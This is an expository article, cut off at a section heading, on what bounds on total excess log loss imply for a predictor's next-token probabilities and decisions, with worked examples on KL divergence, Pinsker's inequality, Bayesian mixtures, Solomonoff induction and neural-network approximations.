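# What a bound on total log loss shows about a language model's predictions and its behaviour on rare inputs

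## Log loss and what it means to bound its sum

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters so that the tokens that come next in the text get high probability. They score its predictions by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The loss is 1 bit for a token given probability 1/2, 2 bits for one given 1/4, and 10 bits for one given 1/1,024. If the model gave probability zero to the token that came next, the loss is infinite.

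Information theorists studied log loss long before it was used to train neural networks, and they have theorems that limit how much more of it a predictor can accumulate than an ideal predictor would. If this total excess is small, the predictor must be nearly right nearly all the time. Whether a small total also rules out bad behaviour on one rare and important input depends on which total the theorem bounds and which distribution is used for the average.

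### Adding up the loss

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, each time taking the earlier tokens into account. The losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so 6 bits in all. The model's probability for the whole text is the product, 1/64, and minus the logarithm of 1/64 is also 6. In general, for a model q and a text x₁ … xₙ:

−log q(x₁) − log q(x₂ | x₁) − … − log q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = −log q(x₁ … xₙ)

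This is the *chain rule*. It holds for every individual text, with no averaging and no assumption about where the text came from. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) points out that any rule for predicting the next token defines a probability distribution over whole texts, and vice versa. It also explains log loss in terms of compression, which is why so many papers on this subject use the term "code length". A predictor with a total loss of 6 bits on a text corresponds to a lossless code that stores the text in 6 bits.

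The equivalence is about probabilities, not computing effort. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a text that states a large number and then its prime factors. Someone composing the whole text can pick two primes first and multiply them, but a program continuing the text from left to right must factor the number, which may take too much computation. So a source can produce text easily and still have next-token probabilities that no practical model will match.

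### Entropy and the excess

Call the true probability distribution that generates the data the *source*, and write it p (some papers call it the environment). The expected loss of a model q on data from p splits into two parts:

expected loss of q = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the *entropy* of the source, the expected loss from predicting with p itself. KL(p‖q), the *KL divergence*, is the average under p of log p(x)/q(x). It is the *excess log loss*, the expected number of extra bits from predicting with q when the data come from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p agree.

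Take a source that produces one of two tokens at each step, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a model that gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The source's entropy is 0.881 bits a token and the model's expected loss is 0.912, so the excess is about 0.031 bits. Two larger numbers nearly cancel to produce it. When the likelier token comes up, the model loses 0.222 bits more than the source would. When the other one comes up the model actually *saves* 0.415 bits, because it gave that token too much probability. Over 1,000 tokens the expected excess is 31 bits, on top of 881 bits that no predictor could expect to avoid. (On any particular run the excess scatters around 31 with a standard deviation of about 9, so a short sample can easily flatter the wrong model.)

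Thirty-one bits is a small part of 912, but it means the source typically gives a 1,000-token text about 2³¹, or two billion, times the probability the model gives it. Someone who counts tokens of the likelier kind will find about 700 in the source's texts and about 600 in the model's, give or take 15, and will almost never confuse the two.

The raw total is a poor quantity to bound. Even a perfect predictor loses 1 bit on every toss of a fair coin, so its total eventually passes any limit, and the same is true for any source that stays random. For English, an older conjecture by Hilberg implies that the loss per character might fall to zero, shrinking like one over the square root of the length. The total would still grow without limit at that rate, though more slowly than in proportion to the text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured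 the loss of four models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, as the context grew to roughly 10,000 characters. On web text the loss per character was still falling at that length, which fits Hilberg's conjecture, but on poetry it seemed to level off.

The *total excess*, which is the excess log loss summed over the whole sequence, can stay finite. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, states the identity that makes it easy to handle. At each step, we average the KL divergence between the source's and the predictor's next-token probabilities over the pasts that the source produces. The sum of these averages over all steps equals the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole sequences.

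Nobody can measure the excess in a real training run, because nobody knows the entropy of the source. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that one can estimate a language model's raw loss, which is an upper bound on the KL divergence, but the divergence itself depends on unknown probabilities. Differences in excess between models are easier to estimate, because the entropy term is the same for all of them. If one model's loss on the source's text is 5 bits per document lower than another's, its excess is also 5 bits lower. For the same reason, minimising expected next-token loss is equivalent to minimising KL(p‖q), as a theorem in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) states.

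A model's loss can match the entropy of its own predictions even when those predictions are far from the true distribution. If a source strictly alternates between A and B, and a model gives each a probability of 1/2 every time, the entropy of its predictions and its loss are both 1 bit, but practically all of that loss is excess. Scheibner and colleagues found that loss and entropy agreed closely at long contexts for three of their four models, and they warn that closeness to the true distribution is only one possible explanation.

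### Three bounds that sound alike

Theorems about log loss often take the form "the predictor loses at most k bits more than …", and at least three quite different statements fit that form.

One bound applies to an *online learner*, a predictor that is told each outcome and updates before the next prediction. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives the classic version for a Bayesian mixture, a predictor that averages many candidate sources, weighted by how well each has predicted so far. If the true source is among the candidates and started with weight w, the learner's total excess, in expectation under that source, is at most log(1/w), however long the sequence runs. A starting weight of 1/1,024 therefore limits the total to 10 bits, so the learner could keep predicting 0.6 where the truth is 0.7 for at most about 320 tokens. This fixed limit requires a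 countable list of candidates. For a family of sources with d continuously adjustable parameters, Hutter's bound contains a term that grows slowly but without limit, like (d/2) log n for a sequence of length n.

A deployed language model is usually a *frozen model*, meaning that its parameters no longer change. It can still adapt to the text in its context, but that adaptation is lost when the next document starts. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, write the assumption for such a model as a cap on an average. The KL divergence over texts of T tokens, divided by T, is at most some small number ε. They mention that people often call ε the "Bayes regret", which is a confusing name. The excess per text is then at most εT, so the assumption allows it to grow with T. The model in the worked example has an ε of 0.031, and its expected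 excess loss is 31 bits on the next thousand tokens and another 31 bits on the thousand after that.

A better training procedure cannot, in general, remove the growth with length. Chen and colleagues construct a family of very simple models, with a single parameter, for which the growth is unavoidable. For any procedure that picks a model from the family after n training examples, there is a source in the family for which, with probability at least 1/4, the excess on a sequence of length H is at least H/4n.

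Another total comes from scoring each new block of training data with the network as it stood after training on all the earlier blocks, then adding up the losses. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this total the prequential code length and subtract from it the final network's loss on the same data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the difference as the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area measures how much the network had to learn, not how far the finished network is from the source. A network that assigned probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 from the start and never changed would have an area of zero, but its loss would still average 0.031 bits per token more than if it had used the source's probabilities.

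The third kind of statement assumes no source. *Regret* is the predictor's loss on one particular sequence minus the loss of the best member of some class, chosen after seeing the whole sequence. Grünwald and Roos work this out for the class of biased coins, each of which gives heads a fixed probability. If a predictor gives heads the probability (heads so far + 1/2) / (tosses so far + 1), its regret grows like half the logarithm of the number of tosses and is between 5 and 6 bits after 1,000 tosses. This holds for every sequence, including one written by an opponent.

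The bound is this general only because it compares the predictor with fixed coins. Suppose the 1,000 tosses alternate between heads and tails. The best fixed coin is the fair one, which has a total log loss of 1,000 bits, and the predictor's total is about 1,005. Its regret is only about 5 bits, even though it has missed a simple pattern. Compared with a source that always alternates in this way, nearly all of those 1,005 bits are excess.

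A bound on regret is also a bound on total excess when the source belongs to the class, because the best member in hindsight never does worse than the source. Otherwise, it only limits how much worse the predictor does than the best member of the class. Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, treat these settings separately and quantify the difference for the task of predicting one held-out symbol, from an alphabet of size m, using the other N − 1 symbols in a sequence. When each symbol is held out in turn, the lowest average regret that a predictor can guarantee on arbitrary sequences is about (m − 1)/N. When a source in the class generates the data independently, it is about half that.

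### From bits to probabilities

Questions about behaviour are mostly questions about probabilities: how much more often might the model do some particular thing than the source would? *Total variation distance* is the natural measure here. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In the two-token example, the event "the likelier token comes up" has probability 0.7 under the source and 0.6 under the model, so the distance is 0.1. *Pinsker's inequality* converts a KL divergence into a cap on this distance:

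total variation ≤ √( (ln 2)/2 × KL in bits )

For one token of the example the right-hand side is 0.104, very close to the true value. (Constants differ from paper to paper. Sason (2015), in *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, for instance, defines total variation as twice the quantity used here, and states the inequality for any base of logarithm.)

The KL divergence in the formula has to cover the whole stretch of text in question, so the cap can become too loose to be useful on long texts. The cap reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits, which takes 93 tokens in the example. Beyond that point Pinsker's inequality is uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. But if the total excess over an entire text were 0.01 bits, no event defined on that text could differ in probability by more than 6 percentage points.

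No inequality of this kind holds in the other direction. Sason notes that the KL divergence can be infinite while the total variation is arbitrarily small. If the source produces some token one time in a million and the model gives it probability zero, the total variation is one in a million and the expected loss is infinite. A model that estimates probabilities by counting gives probability zero to any token absent from its training data.

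The order of the arguments matters. KL(p‖q) is an average under the source p, so each context is weighted by how often the source produces it, and a context the source never produces has no weight. KL(q‖p) is an average over the model's own output, and its value can be very different. In the case of the missing token, KL(q‖p) is about 1.4 millionths of a bit, while KL(p‖q) is infinite.

For a trained language model, p is at best the distribution of its training text. Prompts from users and attackers come from some other distribution, and once the model is continuing its own output, part of the context comes from q. Applying a bound to those cases requires a further argument about how far the distributions can differ. Even for text drawn from p, a bound on the average excess allows a large excess on rare inputs. If one text in a million contains an input on which the model's excess is 10 bits,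 that input adds only 0.00001 bits to the average excess per text.

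## Where bounds on the total come from

The fixed limit on a Bayesian mixture's total excess follows from a fact about sums: a sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as any one of them. Take a finite or countable list of candidate sources, and give each candidate ν a positive prior weight w_ν, so that the weights add up to 1. The mixture ξ gives a text the weighted average of the probabilities that the candidates give it:

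ξ(x₁ … xₙ) = Σ w_ν ν(x₁ … xₙ)

Let μ be the true source and w its weight. The sum contains the term w μ(x₁ … xₙ), and no other term is negative, so

ξ(x₁ … xₙ) ≥ w μ(x₁ … xₙ)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns this into a statement about loss: on every text, the mixture loses at most log(1/w) bits more than the source does. Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (2001), averages this over the texts that μ produces and obtains

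total excess ≤ log(1/w)

The length n does not appear on the right-hand side, so the limit is the same however long the text is. With a million equally weighted candidates, w is one millionth and the limit is just under 20 bits.

The 20-bit bound is easiest to understand when every candidate predicts one fixed sequence with certainty. The mixture's probability for a token is then the share of the remaining weight on candidates that predict that token. When a token with probability 1/2 occurs, the mixture incurs 1 bit of loss and drops half the remaining weight. The true source started with a millionth of the weight and is never eliminated, so the remaining weight cannot halve 20 times. When the candidates are random sources, the weight shifts gradually instead of vanishing, but the same calculation applies.

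The inequality holds for every individual text, whether or not μ is the true source, so it also bounds regret. On any text, even one written by an adversary, the total log loss of a mixture of a million equally weighted candidates is at most 20 bits higher than that of the best candidate for that text. The candidates can be arbitrarily complicated, with long-range dependence or rules that change over time. The true source needs to be among them only when we go from a bound on regret to a bound on excess loss.

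To keep the total loss finite, the averaging has to be over whole texts, which amounts to updating the candidates' weights after each token. Suppose the candidates are "always A" and "always B", each with weight 1/2, and the text is a long run of A's. The mixture gives this text probability 1/2 whatever its length, so it loses 1 bit on the first token and nothing afterwards. A predictor that averaged the candidates' next-token predictions with fixed weights would give A probability 1/2 every time, so it would lose 1 bit on every token and its total loss would grow without limit. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, warns that reusing the prior weights at every step generally produces a different model.

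### Every computable source at once

A short list of candidates gives a small limit, but the true source may not be on it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that is about as long as it could be. *Solomonoff induction* is a Bayesian mixture over every source that a computer program can simulate, and it gives more weight to sources with shorter programs. If the shortest program for a source is K bits long, the source's weight is about 2^−K. (The number K is the source's *Kolmogorov complexity*.) Putting this weight into log(1/w) gives

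total excess ≤ K

up to a constant that depends on the details of the definition. A source that a 1,000-byte program can simulate would cost this predictor at most about 8,000 bits, even though nobody told it which program to look for.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, describe what this means for a program with no randomness, such as a fluid simulation that prints an endless stream of data. If the shortest version of the program is N bits long, Solomonoff induction makes fewer than N prediction errors on the stream. Its total log loss is at most N bits, and each error adds more than 1 bit because the predictor gave the correct next bit a probability below 1/2.

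The length of a program depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) notes that this constant can be large for short strings and can matter in practice. For example, a bound of 8,000 bits in one language might be 100,000 in another.

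The larger problem is that no computer can run Solomonoff induction. Its exact predictions depend on the output of infinitely many programs. Some of these run forever without printing their next symbol, and no general procedure can identify which ones. Any version that a computer can run must leave out some possible sources, and the true source may be one of them.

### Continuous parameters

The log(1/w) argument, at least in its simple form, also fails for a family as ordinary as biased coins. A coin's bias can take uncountably many values, and a smooth prior gives each one zero weight, so log(1/w) is infinite.

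The remedy is to apply the argument to a group of neighbouring candidates. The coin's bias can be estimated from n tosses only to within about 1/√n. All the coins within that distance of the true one predict the tosses almost as well, and together they have a prior weight of about 1/√n. The excess loss is therefore about log √n, or (1/2) log n. With k parameters, the group is a small box with weight about n^(−k/2), and the excess loss is about (k/2) log n. *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* (Clarke and Barron, 1990) showed that the total excess loss of a Bayesian mixture over such a family is (k/2) log n plus a constant. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) obtained a comparable result for sources whose outputs depend on one another and whose statistics change over time.

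A different predictor could not guarantee a much smaller expected total. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) identifies (k/2) log n as the minimax redundancy, the smallest expected total that any predictor can guarantee over the whole family.

For one coin the growth is very slow, reaching about 10 bits after a million tosses. With many parameters, logarithmic growth can still produce a large total. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, give the rate for an alphabet of m symbols as ((m − 1)/2) log(T/m) for a sequence of length T, when m is small compared with T. For a source that draws each token independently from a vocabulary of 50,000, this is about 357,000 bits after a billion tokens. That averages less than 0.0004 bits per token, but a total of 357,000 bits rules out very little about any single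 prediction. This source is also far simpler than language, since it has no grammar or memory.

### When the source is not on the list

If the true source is missing from the class, the mixture can only compete with the members it has. For a source that draws its outputs independently, the total excess splits into two parts:

total excess = n × KL(source‖best member) + regret against the best member

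The earlier source produces its more likely token with probability 0.7. If the class contains only the coins with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, weighted equally, the mixture's total loss is never more than 1 bit above the 0.6 coin's. But the 0.6 coin has an expected excess of 31 bits per thousand tokens, so the mixture's total excess keeps growing at the same rate, however much data there is.

Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, asked whether regret also increases when the source is missing from the hypothesis class. Their class consisted of d-dimensional Gaussian distributions that differ only in their means, which lie in a bounded region. The regret that a predictor can guarantee is asymptotically the same whether the source belongs to this class or is any other distribution that draws its outputs independently. For arbitrary sequences,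 the guarantee is only about 0.72 bits per dimension worse. A standard Bayesian mixture does not achieve the result for independent outputs, and their predictor needed extra protection against sources that occasionally produce extreme values. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, similarly find in a more general setting that regret depends mainly on the hypothesis class and hardly at all on how broad the set of possible sources is.

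### Limited computation and neural networks

A predictor with a limited computing budget will often not have the true source among its hypotheses, because simulating that source may take more computation than the budget allows. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives bounds for this case and then extends them to neural networks. SLT is singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning on neural networks, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, the field that grew out of Solomonoff's work.

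Bushnaq's learner receives inputs one at a time, assigns a probability to each input's yes-or-no label, and is then told the label. Some probabilistic program generates the labels from the inputs. Bushnaq assumes nothing about where the inputs come from, so the kind of input can change partway through. Singular learning theory normally assumes that all inputs are independent draws from one distribution, which makes it hard to apply to a classifier that is trained on photographs of animals outdoors and then used on photographs of animals indoors.

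The learner starts with equal weight on every program of some fixed length L. Simple programs still get more weight in total, because a program of K bits can be padded with L − K useless bits in 2^(L−K) ways without changing what it computes. Programs equivalent to it therefore get at least about 2^−K of the total weight, and the Solomonoff bound of K bits follows as before.

Now give every program a limit on memory and running time. The learner becomes computable, but the program that generates the labels may not fit within the limits. For any program q that does fit, Bushnaq shows that

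learner's total loss ≤ total loss of q + length of q

If q imitates the source perfectly, the bound is again a fixed limit on the total excess. If q is slightly wrong on each label, the learner may be too, and the errors add up. A useful bound therefore requires a short, fast and accurate q. Bushnaq observes that such predictors often seem to exist in practice, but admits not knowing why and expects that some problems have none.

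The bound for neural networks replaces counting programs with measuring volumes. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a bounded region of parameter space, of volume V. Choose any parameter setting θ and a tolerance ε, and let V_ε be the volume of all settings whose log-probabilities stay within ε of θ's on every possible input. These settings have prior weight V_ε/V, and on n labels each of them loses at most nε bits more than θ. So

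learner's total loss ≤ total loss of θ + nε + log(V/V_ε)

The last term is the number of bits needed to specify θ to the required precision. Suppose that one part in 2^1,000,000 of the volume matches θ to within 0.001 bits per label. After a billion labels, the learner has lost at most 2 million bits more than θ, with a million from finding the right region and a million from the tolerance. A smaller ε reduces the loss from the tolerance but increases the loss from finding the region. If all k parameters matter independently, V_ε shrinks like ε^k, and the best choice of ε gives an excess loss of about k log n. This is twice Clarke and Barron's rate because the bound requires agreement on every possible input instead of on average over a known distribution.

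The bound is attractive because it still holds when the inputs change, but its assumptions are strong. The learner must update its weights over the entire parameter space by Bayes' rule, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through that space. The learner must also keep receiving correct labels after the inputs change. In the animal example, the total covers the indoor photographs too, but the learner could incur much of the remaining allowed loss on the first few of them. Nobody has measured V_ε for a large network. Bushnaq asks whether sampling methods already used in singular learning theory could estimate it, but leaves the question open.

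It is also unclear how closely a network's prior resembles a prior over programs. Bushnaq conjectures that a learner over programs, given enough time and memory, would predict nearly as well as a learner over any type of network. The reverse is probably false in general, because the definition of a network used here is loose enough to include families of polynomials. The reverse might still hold for architectures that can simulate a general-purpose computer, such as transformers that write their reasoning step by step, but Bushnaq could not find a proof.

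### Do trained language models behave like mixtures?

A language model's developers never list sources or assign them weights. There is an argument that training produces a mixture anyway, and that the log(1/w) bound then applies to the model's predictions within its context.

Suppose each training text is produced by picking a source, with probability w_ν for source ν, and then drawing the text from that source. The distribution of training texts is then the mixture ξ, so the expected loss of a network q is lowest when q equals ξ. A network that reaches this minimum gives the same next-token probabilities as the Bayesian mixture. Its parameters are frozen, but as it reads a text, its predictions shift towards those of the sources that fit the text so far. Genewein and colleagues call such a network an *amortized* Bayesian predictor, because training does the work of updating in advance.

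If a source accounts for one in a thousand training texts, the ideal network's total log loss on a text from that source is at most 10 bits more than the source's own, however long the text is. The ideal network has no excess loss relative to the training distribution as a whole. The weight w is the source's share of the training data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this point against looser comparisons with Solomonoff induction, since minimising log loss means matching whatever distribution the data have, and nothing in the objective explicitly favours sources with short programs. A simple source that is rare in the training data has a small w and therefore a weak bound.

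The argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions "unrealistic", but in small experiments trained networks came close to the ideal. They trained several kinds of network on binary sequences from randomly generated sources in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. An efficient algorithm computes the exact Bayesian predictions for these sources. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 symbols, the same length as in training, the largest transformer matched the exact algorithm's total excess. Genewein and colleagues report a similar result for sources whose statistics change abruptly at unknown points. Their networks' totals were within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact algorithm's on sequences of 256 symbols.

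The agreement broke down when Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the same networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols. The transformers failed, while the LSTM, an older recurrent design, did better. The exact algorithm works at any length. Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is the way transformers encode positions, since training had covered only positions up to 256. A network can therefore have nearly the ideal total over its training length and a far worse one soon afterwards. The proof of the log(1/w) bound has no such limit on length, because a true mixture has no training length.

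Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random programs to approximate Solomonoff induction itself. Nobody can compute the ideal predictions in this case, so they compared the networks with a loose upper limit based on the length of the programs that generated the sequences. All the networks did better than this limit, and their total excess was larger for sequences with longer programs, as the theory suggests.

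For full-size language models the evidence is more mixed. If the order of some examples carries no information, a Bayesian mixture that treats them as exchangeable must reach the same conclusion in any order. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of Bayesian interpretations of machine learning, reports that real language models only partially pass such tests and that their predictions are sensitive to the order of examples in the context. Genewein and colleagues accept this evidence and attribute the results to the gap between actual models and the theoretical optimum. That reply seems fair, but it means that the size of the gap is what matters.

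The gap between the model q and the ideal mixture ξ adds a third term to the loss, after the source's entropy and the ideal mixture's excess loss. The average of this term over sources, weighted by their training proportions, is KL(ξ‖q). Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that on a single source of weight w, the term can be larger than this average by a factor of about 1/w.

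### How the total grows in practice

Even a perfect amortized mixture would have no fixed limit on its total log loss across documents, because it starts over with each one. If each document can add 10 bits to the total, a million documents can add 10 million.

Within a document, a finite context window can create excess loss that training cannot remove. According to Suwandi, this excess is exactly the information about the next output that the discarded text would have added to what the predictor kept. In Suwandi's smallest example, a source produces a random bit and then repeats it. A predictor that no longer has access to the first bit incurs a loss of 1 bit on the second, however long it is trained. In a long text that keeps referring back to things outside the window, losses like this recur.

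Genewein and colleagues expect some gap to persist in practice, because real networks are finite and human text does not cover the outputs of all programs. For a frozen model, the total gap grows in proportion to the amount of text. An average gap of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 10 billion bits over a trillion tokens of use, far more than a theorem with a fixed limit would allow.

The model keeps learning during training, so its excess per token falls. For the total excess to grow only logarithmically, as it does for a mixture over a parametric family, the excess on the nth token must shrink like 1/n. For the total to stay below a fixed limit, the excess must shrink faster than that. Developers usually fit the loss of language models with a power law plus a constant floor, and the exponent on the amount of data is typically well below 1. If the excess falls like n^−β with β less than 1,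 the total grows like n^(1−β), without limit. With an exponent of 0.3, for example, ten times as much data halves the excess per token and multiplies the total by five. If the excess had fallen to 0.05 bits by the trillionth token, the total by then would be about 71 billion bits.

This calculation favours the model because it assumes that the excess approaches zero. The floor in such a fit includes both the entropy of the text and any excess that a network of that size would never eliminate. Nobody knows the entropy, so the fit cannot separate the two. If even a small part of the floor is excess, the total eventually grows in proportion to n during training too.

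Some of the growth in total loss is unavoidable for any learner that starts with little information about the data. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives an inequality for the losses summed over training, with each token scored before the network trains on it. This sum plus the length of the training program is at least the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. For example, suppose a source has a built-in table of a billion random bits and outputs them in order. The source can predict its own output with zero loss, but a network that starts from a short training program must accumulate a loss of about a billion bits over the table. Human text contains many arbitrary facts, such as names, dates and telephone numbers, and each one that a learner could not have worked out from the rest adds to its total loss.

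### A limit on every computable predictor

Larger networks and more data can reduce these losses, but Suwandi proves that no single computable predictor can keep its total excess loss bounded relative to a mixture that includes every computable sequence.

The proof builds a sequence designed to defeat a given predictor. At each step, compute the predictor's probability that the next bit is 1, to within 1/8. If the computed value is at most 1/2, make the next bit 1, and otherwise make it 0. The predictor then never gives the actual next bit a probability above 5/8, so it loses at least log(8/5), or about 0.68 bits, at every step. Because the predictor is computable, so is the sequence. The mixture therefore includes it with some positive weight w, and loses at most log(1/w) bits on it in total. Averaging over everything the mixture might produce, Suwandi finds that the predictor's total excess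 over H steps is at least

0.68 × w × H − 1

which passes any limit as H increases.

The same construction shows why Solomonoff induction is incomputable. If a program could calculate its predictions, there would be a computable sequence on which Solomonoff induction lost 0.68 bits at every step, which would contradict its own bound. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg concluded in 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties.

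The averaged result is a weak practical warning. The weight w belongs to a sequence whose program has to reproduce the predictor's own calculations. For a network whose parameters contain a billion bits of incompressible information, w could be as small as 2^−1,000,000,000, and the lower bound would stay negative for longer than any computer will ever run. On the defeating sequence itself, the loss is 0.68 bits from the first step, but such a sequence is extremely unlikely to turn up by chance.

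Suwandi also notes that the theorem does not rule out predictors that vary with sequence length, guarantees over a fixed length, or smaller classes of sources. A mixture of a million computable candidates is computable and keeps its 20-bit limit, because the sequence that would defeat it is not among those candidates. A language model with a maximum context length makes its predictions within a fixed length, so the theorem does not rule out a small total excess on a single document.

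## How a bounded total forces predictions towards the truth

The excess log loss on each prediction is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. If these excesses add up to at most C bits in expectation, the expected number of predictions with an excess of e bits or more is at most C/e. The mixture of a million equally weighted candidates has a limit of 20 bits, so we should expect at most 200 predictions with an excess of 0.1 bits or more, and at most 20 with an excess of 1 bit or more, however long the text is.

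Pinsker's inequality lets us measure errors in probability instead of bits. If the total variation distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities is δ, the excess is at least 2.9δ² bits. An error of 0.1 adds at least 0.029 bits, so a total of 20 bits allows at most about 690 errors of that size, or about 69,000 errors of 0.01.

Hutter states the limit for two measures of error. Write μₜ(x) and ξₜ(x) for the probabilities that the source and the mixture give to token x at step t. Then

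Σₜ E[ Σₓ (μₜ(x) − ξₜ(x))² ] ≤ 0.693 C

Σₜ E[ Σₓ (√μₜ(x) − √ξₜ(x))² ] ≤ 0.693 C

The factor 0.693 is ln 2, which converts bits to nats. The first line bounds the summed squared error. In the second line, the inner sum is the *Hellinger distance* (the name sometimes refers to its square root), which is more sensitive than squared error to errors in small probabilities. For a source with two tokens, predicting 0.0101 when the truth is 0.0001 adds about 80 times as much to the Hellinger distance as predicting 0.51 when the truth is 0.5.

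These limits are on expected numbers, and an unlucky text could contain more bad predictions. The simplest argument only shows that the count exceeds 100 times its limit with probability at most 1%. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) proves a much sharper bound for mixtures. For example, predicting 0.8 for a fair coin is an error of about 0.1 in Hellinger distance. The mixture of a million candidates is expected to make at most 139 predictions that bad, and the probability that it makes twice as many is at most one in a thousand. The proof relies on the mixture's loss staying within 20 bits of the source's on every text, not only on average.

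### Why the predictions converge

Suppose the total excess over an infinite sequence has a finite expectation. If the excesses along a text had any positive probability of adding up to infinity, that expectation would be infinite, so their sum is finite with probability 1. A sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms shrink to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, the predictor's next-token probabilities therefore converge to the source's with probability 1 on a text drawn from the source.

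This is convergence of the *difference* between two probabilities, which constrains their ratio only weakly when the true probability is shrinking. Hutter uses the Hellinger bound to show that the ratio also tends to 1, but only for the tokens that occur. For a token that never occurs, the ratio can grow without limit.

Hutter's example has two equally weighted candidates. The true source produces B at step t with probability 1/(2t³), and otherwise A. The other candidate gives B a probability of 1/(2t²). There is a 45% chance that the source never produces a B, and in that case about 44% of the mixture's weight stays on the wrong candidate. At step 1,000, the true probability of B is then one in two billion, while the mixture's is about one in 4.5 million. The difference between them is negligible, but the mixture overestimates B's probability by a factor of more than 400, and this factor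 grows in proportion to t.

### From predictions to decisions

People usually want predictions in order to act on them. The simplest decision is to guess the next token by naming the one with the highest predicted probability. Even someone who knows the source will guess wrong sometimes, if the source is random. Let E be the expected number of mistakes that this informed guesser makes over some stretch of text. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, proves that a guesser who relies on the mixture makes at most

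D + √(4ED + D²)

more mistakes in expectation, where D is the total excess in nats. The extra mistakes therefore grow at most like the square root of the mistakes that nobody could avoid. Take a source that gives its likelier token a probability of 0.7, and a total excess of 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. Over 10,000 tokens the informed guesser makes 3,000 mistakes and the mixture's user at most about 420 more. Over a million tokens the figures are 300,000 and about 4,100, so the surplus falls from 14% to 1.4%.

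For this source the bound is far too loose. The user does worse than the informed guesser only when naming the less likely token, which requires the mixture to give at least 1/2 to a token whose true probability is 0.3. Each such prediction has an excess of at least 0.119 bits, so 20 bits allow at most 168 of them. Each raises the chance of a mistake by 0.4, so the expected number of extra mistakes is at most about 67, however long the text is. More generally, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that if a two-token source's true probabilities always stay at least ε away from 1/2, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most D/ε.

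The square root appears when the true probabilities are close to even. If a token's true probability is 1/2 + δ, predicting the other token adds 2δ expected mistakes but may use up only about 2.9δ² bits. As δ shrinks, the same 20 bits allow more wrong choices, until the length of the text limits their number. For a text of n tokens, the number of extra mistakes is greatest when δ is about 2.6/√n, which gives roughly 5.3√n. Hutter shows that no predictor can improve on the general bound in the worst case.

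If the source is deterministic, the informed guesser makes no mistakes and the mixture's user makes at most log(1/w) mistakes. This limit is the best possible. For example, suppose the candidates are the roughly one million strings of 20 bits, each followed by zeros forever. Whatever rule the guesser follows, one of the candidates contradicts all of the first 20 guesses.

Similar bounds hold for other decisions. Hutter considers someone choosing each morning between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one, while the sunglasses have a loss of 0 in the sun and 1 in the rain. The umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 1/8. For any losses between 0 and 1, the expected extra loss from relying on the mixture satisfies the formula above, where E is now the expected loss of the informed decisions.

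Two conditions limit how useful this result is when the stakes are high. First, loss is measured in units of the worst possible outcome. Even if the informed decision-maker loses nothing, the formula allows someone using the model's predictions an expected loss of 2D, or about 28 units for a total of 20 bits. That is tolerable if the worst outcome is wet clothes, but not if it is a fatal accident. Second, the decisions must not affect what happens next, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains.

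A predictor can make the best possible guesses even when its probabilities are wrong. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and a predictor always gives one of them probability 1/4 when its true probability is 1/3. It always guesses the other token, as would a guesser that knew the true probability, so it makes no extra mistakes, but its total excess log loss grows without limit.

### Agreement about the entire future

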